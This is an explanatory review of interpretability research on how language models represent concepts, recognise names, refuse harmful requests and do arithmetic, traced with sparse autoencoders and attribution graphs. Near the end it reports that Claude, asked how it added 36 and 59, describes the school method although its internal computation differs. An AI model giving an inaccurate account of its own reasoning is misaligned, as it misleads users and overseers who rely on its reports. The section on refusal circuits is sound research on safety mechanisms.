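Related features tend to point in similar directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used this to search for concepts that need more than one direction. They linked every pair of SAE features with similar enough directions and treated each connected group as a cluster. In GPT-2, one cluster contained features for days of the week, another for months and a third for years of the twentieth century. When they reconstructed the model's activations from one of these clusters alone, the points formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

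A circle takes two numbers to describe, but so do many things that are really two separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore counted a feature as multi-dimensional only if it could not be split either into parts that vary independently or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail the first condition if they varied independently, and a list of dog breeds would fail the second. The three calendar clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score based on these conditions. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other clusters with a clear meaning.

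The reason for the circles may lie in the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, started from word vectors, where the mathematics is simple. If $w_i$ is the vector of word $i$, training leads approximately to:

$$w_i \cdot w_j \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i\,P_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i P_j$ is how often they would do so by chance. Words that often appear together therefore get similar vectors. For two months, the right-hand side depends almost entirely on the gap between them: March and April appear together about as much more often than chance as October and November. The vectors must have the same property, and after subtracting the average of all twelve, their strongest component is a circle:

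$$w_m \approx a\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of the month and $a$ is the radius of the circle. The dot product of the points for months $m$ and $n$ is $a^2\cos(2\pi(m-n)/12)$, which depends only on the gap $m-n$, as required. December and January are neighbours because the cosine repeats every twelve months.

The circle of months still appeared in word vectors when the group removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Their explanation is that many other words also vary in use with the time of year and so carry the same information. The proof covers word vectors, but its predictions also matched the activations of large language models. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) proved a more general version, which gives both the circle of months and the circle of fifths for musical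 chords.

### Whether the model uses the circle

If the circle comes from word statistics, a model might have it without using it. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it solved only 8 of 49 problems like "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues therefore tested the two larger models by moving the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replacing the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The rest of the model therefore uses the position on the circle to identify the day.

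Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates months by ordinary addition instead of counting forward around the circle. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, with the same neurons it uses for other sums, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Even when the model had given the wrong month, the copied activation often produced the right sum. The circle is present where the model reads "August", and a circle for the answer appears in late layers, but the researchers couldn't find one at the point where the addition takes place.

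Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, since "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt the interpretation. Clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. On prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

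When a sentence put a flight "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days, so the space between two days didn't represent doubt about which day was meant, either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They tested only weekdays, which are separate by nature, so the model could still represent a concept like colour continuously.

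### One concept in three languages

The circles involve a few words in one language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, uses the same concepts in different languages. They prompted it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They extracted features with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which is related to the SAE, but each CLT feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. They then used an attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other on a single prompt.

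The three graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while a separate group of features tracked the language of the prompt and selected the word in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups that the team called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of those appeared in all three graphs after the team removed the less influential features.

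To test this account, the team changed one part at a time:

- **Operation.** They suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Operand.** At the word for "small", they replaced the features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
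- **Language.** They replaced the features that detect the prompt's language with those for another language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

These results are strong evidence that the model handles the three parts separately. The first swap, though, needed unnaturally strong synonym features. The team set them to six times their strength on the English prompt, and in all three languages the answer changed only when the multiplier reached about four. The graphs also miss a link between the antonym features and the answer. These features seem to affect the answer by changing which positions the attention heads attend to, and the method treats attention patterns as fixed.

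A broader test used paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. For each pair of versions, the team divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. As expected, the overlap was low in the first and last layers, which process the particular words of the input and output. It was much higher in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different writing system.

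### Do models think in English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had concluded instead, in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. They applied the logit lens to sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry much of the meaning, the middle layers gave something close to the English word before the model turned it into the target language. Steering also worked better with directions computed from English text than from text in the prompt's language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) had also used the logit lens, and Lindsey and colleagues describe its position as intermediate, with representations that are multilingual but most aligned with English.

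The logit lens can output only tokens, and every token belongs to one or more languages. A concept shared by all languages would therefore appear as an English word if it lay closest to one. Lindsey and colleagues found such a bias toward English in Claude. Its multilingual features for "large" raise the English word's score directly, and more strongly than they raise the scores of its translations, which depend more on language-specific features. English quotation marks also inhibit features that would otherwise suppress the English word. The researchers describe the representation as multilingual, with English as the default output.

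Most of the logit-lens evidence fits this description. The steering result is harder to explain as a quirk of the lens, and the swaps in Claude don't refute it, because the synonym and heat features both came from English prompts. The swaps show that features found in English work in French and Chinese, but they don't show whether those found in French would work as well in English.

The preference for English is not universal, either. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, a model family not centred on English. This suggests the preference depends on the training text, although the lens could have missed a weaker preference.

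### Recognising a name

A model also needs to detect when it lacks a fact. Training on ordinary text discourages this, because a plausible guess is usually the best continuation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, and it wrote "Pickleball". When they instead asked the assistant which sport he plays, it apologised and wrote that it could find no record of such a person.

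Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found part of the mechanism. They used SAEs to identify directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. These directions disrupted the attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the last token, the final step in Geva and colleagues' account. They also changed whether the chat model refused to answer, even though the SAEs had been trained on the model before chat training. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

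Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the link between recognition and refusal in Claude and traced more of the path between them. They found that features that respond to almost any conversation with the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which therefore seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group further. Nothing suppressed the group when the model was asked about Michael Batkin. Features related to Michael Jordan, however, activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

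To test this, the team switched on the "known" features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But switching on the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Other interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

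The account also suggests how a model can make something up. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the team turned those "known" features down far enough, the model refused to answer. Asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on the team, it said it couldn't name a paper with confidence, and none of the "known" features were active.

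On this account, hallucinations occur when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. That is plausible and specific enough to test, but the Karpathy example is a single traced case, so it doesn't show how many of a model's false statements arise this way.

### From separate harms to a "harmful request"

Refusing a dangerous request also depends on connections between concepts. Claude 3.5 Haiku would write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. To see how such refusals work in general, Lindsey and colleagues estimated how strongly the CLT's features influence one another across many texts rather than on one prompt. They started from a general "harmful request" feature and traced both the features that influence it and the features it influences.

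Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, feed into the "harmful request" features. The features for particular dangers mostly respond to ordinary documents like those in the training text, while the "harmful request" features typically respond in conversations where a user asks the assistant for something harmful. The "harmful request" features then feed into features for refusal. On 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. They fell loosely into several groups, so refusal does not seem to depend on a single yes-or-no signal.

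The team hypothesises that the model first learns about many kinds of harm separately, and that fine-tuning, the later training that turns it into an assistant, then connects them to a general concept that triggers refusal. As evidence, they report that feature sets trained only on the kind of text used before fine-tuning contained very few refusal features. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because such text contains few refusals by an assistant for the features to capture. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would be a better test. Ferrando and colleagues came closer to this by using directions found before chat training to change refusals afterwards, but those refusals concerned unknown entities, not harmful requests.

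## How can the steps behind one answer be traced?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences. A list of active features can't show which happened, since a feature for Texas could be active only because texts about Dallas often mention Texas, without affecting the answer. To trace the computation, researchers have to find out what activated each feature and what the feature then changed.

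### From features to circuits

An SAE describes a model's activations at one place, but a behaviour often depends on features in many layers, and not every active feature matters to it (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*). Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore linked SAE features into circuits, which are sets of connected features that carry out a computation. Earlier circuits, such as the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, consisted of whole attention heads or neurons, which are hard to interpret. SAE features are easier to interpret, so in one application a person could pick out those that were irrelevant to a classifier's task. Ablating them made the classifier work better on new kinds of data.

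Researchers can find the features in a circuit by ablating each active feature in turn, but this takes a full run of the model for every feature. Marks and colleagues instead used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. This is much faster but less accurate. The path between two SAE features usually runs through non-linear MLP neurons, so the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of ablation well.

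The same non-linearity makes it hard to determine how much each feature contributed to an output. Suppose a neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features. If both are 1, the output is 1. Removing either feature reduces it to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole output, and the two contributions add up to twice what the neuron produced.

Transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used to find circuits in 2024, avoid this problem. A transcoder is built like an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Its features replace the layer's neurons, so the path from one feature to the next no longer has to pass through those neurons.

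### The cross-layer transcoder

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method behind the Claude results in the previous section. In its cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the strengths of the features in layer $\ell$ are:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer. The CLT then predicts the output of the layer's MLP from the features of this layer and every earlier one:

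$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature in layer 3 thus has one decoder direction for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the last layer. Training minimises the sum of two losses. One is the reconstruction error, added up over all $L$ layers, where $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

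The other keeps the features sparse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of features per layer, $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder directions, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1. A strongly active feature therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strong it is, so this penalty comes closer to counting active features than the L1 penalty does.

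Letting features write to many layers, as a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does, makes the circuits shorter. In many models, the values in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying a piece of information to stop later additions from obscuring it. A separate transcoder for each layer represents each round of amplification as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", such per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in the first layer. However, the CLT's structure then differs from the model's own, so it can misrepresent the model's mechanism.

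The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. They estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours.

### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing the real MLP outputs in every layer with the CLT's predictions gives a replacement model. Its errors compound from layer to layer, and in tests on a small 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a closer copy of the original model for each prompt, called the local replacement model.

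To build the local replacement model, researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each real MLP output and the CLT's prediction. They add these differences back as constants, called error nodes. They also fix the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each position) at the values the original model computed. Finally, they fix the normalisation. The original model divides the numbers in the residual stream by a measure of their overall size before a layer reads them, and the local replacement model always divides by the value recorded in the original run.

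Every activation and output now matches the original model's exactly on this prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match however poor the CLT is, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The fixed values make the interactions between features linear. Once the attention patterns are fixed, doubling the strength of a feature doubles what a head carries from it. Normalization is also linear when it divides by a fixed number, and the CLT features replace the neurons, which were non-linear. The only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold.

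### How incoming edges add up

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the value:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of it on the target. If no attention is involved, $w_{s \to t}$ measures how well the source's decoder directions, added up over the layers in between, line up with the target's encoder direction. If attention heads also carry the source's output to the target, their contribution is added, scaled by the fixed attention weights. The target's input before its threshold is the sum of all its incoming edges:

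$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a feature for saying "Austin" has a threshold of 2 and these incoming edges:

| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| An inhibiting feature | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.2 |

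The edges sum to 3.5, which is above the threshold, so the "Austin" feature is active at that strength. Removing the "Texas" feature would lower the sum to 1.5 and switch the "Austin" feature off. Removing the direct edge from "Dallas" would lower it to 2.9, and the feature would stay on. These contributions add up exactly to the total, unlike those to the neuron described earlier. Tracing stops at the error node, which has no incoming edges and no readable meaning.

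### Pruning and grouping

Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by working out how much each node influences the output. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they sum to 1. In the invented example, the edges without their signs sum to 4.5, so the "Texas" feature accounts for 2.0/4.5, or 44%, of the input to the "Austin" feature. If the "Austin" feature in turn supplied half the input to the output token, "Texas" would have an influence of 22% along that path. With these shares in a matrix $A$, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is:

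$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

$A$ covers one-step paths, $A^2$ covers two-step paths, and so on. $I$ is the identity matrix. The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the most important edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

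A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, many of which have similar roles. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features are active on the word "Digital", each for different contexts or capitalisation. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features had positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers grouped them by hand into a "supernode". Such groups are necessary because a CLT often divides one role among many features. The team collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

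The team tried to automate the grouping of features, but no method handled all the cases they needed. The simplified diagrams in their papers therefore depend on human judgement about which features belong together and which to show. The researchers deliberately leave out some features that the model needs but that seem uninteresting, such as those that indicate a prompt is a maths problem.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

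Lindsey and colleagues used the Dallas prompt as their introductory example. It is one of their successes; the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features for saying the name of a capital. Both sets then activate features for saying "Austin". The researchers concluded that Claude does take two steps, but that it also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

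They then tested this account on Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength, and measured the effect on the other groups and on the answer:

- **Dallas.** Suppressing these features weakened those for Texas and for saying "Austin" but hardly affected those for saying a capital. Claude named other state capitals instead.
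- **Capital.** Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened those for saying a capital and for saying "Austin" but hardly affected those for Texas.
- **Say a capital.** Suppressing these features made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They ran a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas and found the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

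A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer, so later parts of the model must take a state as input and find its capital. But the test doesn't show how much the memorised link and this two-step route each normally contribute, because the researchers suppressed one state's features and added another's strongly enough to override anything the link contributed. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some required adding the new features more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into this circuit.

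### What the tests can confirm

Some of these effects were bound to occur. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so to suppress it the researchers first calculate what the MLP outputs would be without it, up to some chosen layer. They then hold those outputs fixed and run the rest of the model. Up to the chosen layer, the change can affect other features only directly, and the graph's edges describe these direct effects. If the graph has an edge from Dallas to Texas and the Texas features read from a layer within this range, suppressing Dallas must weaken Texas, so observing this confirms nothing about the original model.

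Indirect effects beyond that layer do test the CLT's predictions. Suppose feature A excites B, and B excites C. When researchers suppress A, the intervention itself guarantees that B drops, but C drops only if the model's real neurons respond as the CLT predicts. C might not drop if the link from B to C exists only in the replacement model, or if something missing from the graph outweighs that link.

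Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which don't depend on how anyone defines or measures features. By that standard, the answer "Sacramento" is much better evidence for the Texas step than the weakening of the Texas features.

The tests are still coarse. The researchers usually change whole groups of features and often have to push them well outside their normal range to alter the answer, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Such tests can show that a step exists and which way it pushes the answer, but they are poor evidence of how strongly it does so. In a less selective check, the team removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the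 graphs' predictions.

### From one prompt to many

A graph covers one prompt, so the Dallas graph doesn't show how Claude finds state capitals in general. The CLT does contain connections that are the same for every prompt. For a source $s$ and a target $t$ at the same token position, the part of the weight that doesn't pass through attention is:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell}\Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$$

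The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads the stream. Since all features share one residual stream, nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active on the same text. Many of the largest values of $V_{st}$ are therefore meaningless. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by taking into account how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

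$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Here, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text, and TWERA stands for "target-weighted expected residual attribution". In the paper's example, many more of the top connections made sense after this correction. The correction is unreliable for inhibition because if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and the formula gives their connection a value of zero.

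### Open tools and replications

At first, only Anthropic could trace circuits in this way, and Claude's weights are not public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced a free software library for open models. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the work with the research group Decode. Anyone can also make graphs in a web browser on Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools.

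Hanna and colleagues used the library they describe to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than those Anthropic sells. They too found features for Texas. Before any intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. They then multiplied the strengths of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times the strength they had on the Oakland prompt. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. When they suppressed features for Spanish in another test, the model continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

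In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint review of such replications. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the Gemma graph also contained the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, as well as the step through Texas. In Llama 3.2 1B, the graphs contained features that track where a clause ends. These affect how the model reads an ambiguous opening like "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Changing these features changed how the model continued the sentence. By then, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The review also compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The CLTs captured more of the computation, but on GPT-2 the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

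The Gemma results show that the Texas step is not unique to Claude. They are not fully independent of the original studies, because two of the library paper's four authors also worked on those studies. However, EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions of the software.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 11. Work from 2023 had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports CLT features that also favour larger numbers, but the task is divided among them differently. One promotes years above about 60 with no clear dependence on the year in the prompt. Another affects the answer only when that year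 is between 6 and 14. The CLT found relevant parts of the mechanism without guidance, but someone who saw only the graph for 1711 could easily miss the general rule.

The tools continued to develop in 2026. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists ready-made transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and for OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model. Arora and colleagues repeated one of the Claude case studies in an open model, using that model's own neurons, and got similar results. Researchers may therefore be able to trace circuits for some behaviours without training transcoders.

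### Tracing attention

Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Earlier work on induction heads, described by Elhage and colleagues in 2021, does explain this step. These heads attend to "Sally" because it came after the previous "Aunt".

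The same gap can hide the most important part of an answer. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the choice to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct option and showed through interventions that these mattered, but could only guess how they directed the model's attention.

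In outline, the solution is to split up the attention score, which measures how well a query matches a key. Both are linear in the residual stream once the normalisation is fixed. If the stream at the current position is a sum of features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $d_i$, and at an earlier position a sum with strengths $b_j$ and directions $e_j$, the score is, apart from errors and constants:

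$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_j\big)$$

$W_{QK}$ combines the matrices that the head uses to make queries and keys. Each term belongs to a pair of features. In the "Aunt Sally" text, an induction head should have a large term for the pair "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". The number of pairs makes this analysis difficult. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for each pair of positions, and one task may be split across several heads.

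Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended attribution graphs to attention later in 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation*. Hanna and colleagues say this line of work adds SAEs trained on attention or the residual stream. According to the joint review, nobody had reproduced this work on open models as of August 2025. By mid-2026, Neuronpedia featured Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention, a tool from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai. Outside researchers can use it to make graphs that include the matching of queries and keys.

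## How do models reason and calculate before they answer?

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run from the first layer to the last. On the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku did two steps of reasoning in one pass. One traced prompt can't show how common this is, but two studies from 2024 used large collections of similar questions to look for it in open models.

### Two facts in one pass

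In latent multi-hop reasoning, a model retrieves one fact, uses it to find a second, and writes only the final answer. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it could identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother, Lula. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested these steps separately in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 45,595 such prompts (*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, 2024).

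To test the first step, the researchers changed the song to one by another singer, such as "Thriller", and used the logit lens to compare the two prompts. In about 70% of cases, Stevie Wonder's name scored higher when the prompt mentioned his song, against 50% by chance. To test the second step, they altered the activations to raise the name's score. In about 60% of cases, the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Both tests succeeded for about 40% of prompts, against 25% by chance. If the two results were unrelated, success rates of 70% and 60% would give about 42%, so the average gives little sign that the two steps tend to succeed on the same prompts.

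The results also varied widely between question types. For up to 23% of the types, strong evidence for both steps appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) suggest why the second step can fail. They studied six LLaMA and Pythia models on questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is", they discarded the question, because the model could answer it without working out who the performer was. To find where each name first appeared in the model, they copied activations into a separate prompt that led the model to describe in words what those activations represented. On questions that LLaMA 2 13B got right, the intermediate name (here John Lennon) first appeared around layer 8 of 40 on average, at the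 end of "the performer of Imagine". The answer first appeared around layer 17, at the last token.

A forward pass can't return to an earlier layer, so if the model identifies Lennon too late, the layers best able to retrieve facts about him may already have run. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate name appeared around layer 9 when the model answered correctly, and around layer 12 when it could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them.

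To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue. This "back-patching" corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token position. But they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. They expect chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its reasoning, to be far more effective in practice. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is available from the first layer of the next forward pass.

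Correct answers alone are weak evidence of two-step reasoning, even in better models. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" just because her name often appears near that country's in the training text. Replacing the intermediate step, as Anthropic did with Texas and California, is a better test.

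Models can therefore reason in two steps within one pass, but in these studies they did so reliably only for some kinds of fact. The LLaMA and Pythia models are several generations old by late 2026, so the rates may be different in current models.

### 36 + 59

Arithmetic is easier to study because researchers can test every combination of inputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and Lindsey and colleagues describe two main paths in the attribution graph. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the pair feature a "lookup table" feature because it works like an entry in a memorised addition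 table.

The two paths determine the answer only when combined. If the estimate of 92 is off by at most 5, the sum lies between 87 and 97, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

The model can combine the two paths by adding up their scores. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one path adds 5 to the score of every number from 88 to 97, and the other adds 5 to the score of every number ending in 5. Then 95 gets 10, eighteen other numbers get 5, and the rest get 0. If the model is choosing among the numbers from 0 to 99, the softmax gives 95 a probability of 89%. With only one of the paths, 95 would get about 9%. In Claude, the paths also combine before the output, in features for sums ending in 95.

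Anthropic's researchers tested this account by suppressing parts of each path. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the features for the size of the sum hardly changed, and the model answered 98. The first digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the 9 instead, the model answered 91, not the 92 that the same logic (6 + 6) predicts, so the first match may be partly a coincidence.

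The lookup step is necessary because of how features work. Before its threshold, a feature adds up what it receives from the two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the contributions of the two numbers, and $c$ is a constant. It follows that:

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If a feature is above its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be above it for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model first needs features for particular combinations, which later features can bring together.

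Claude doesn't report any of this when asked how it got 95, and instead describes the method taught in schools.

### The same lookup in other texts

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model predicted that the observation would end at minute 45.

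It is also active in academic citations, for example when the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this prediction contains five features that also appear in plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model is adding. Llama similarly reuses its ordinary addition neurons for calculations with months, as described earlier. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition.

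Sometimes the result of a lookup is only an intermediate step. For example, Claude completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9", but other features, which respond to the type of expression, help it use the 9 in the multiplication instead.

### Heuristics or rotation?

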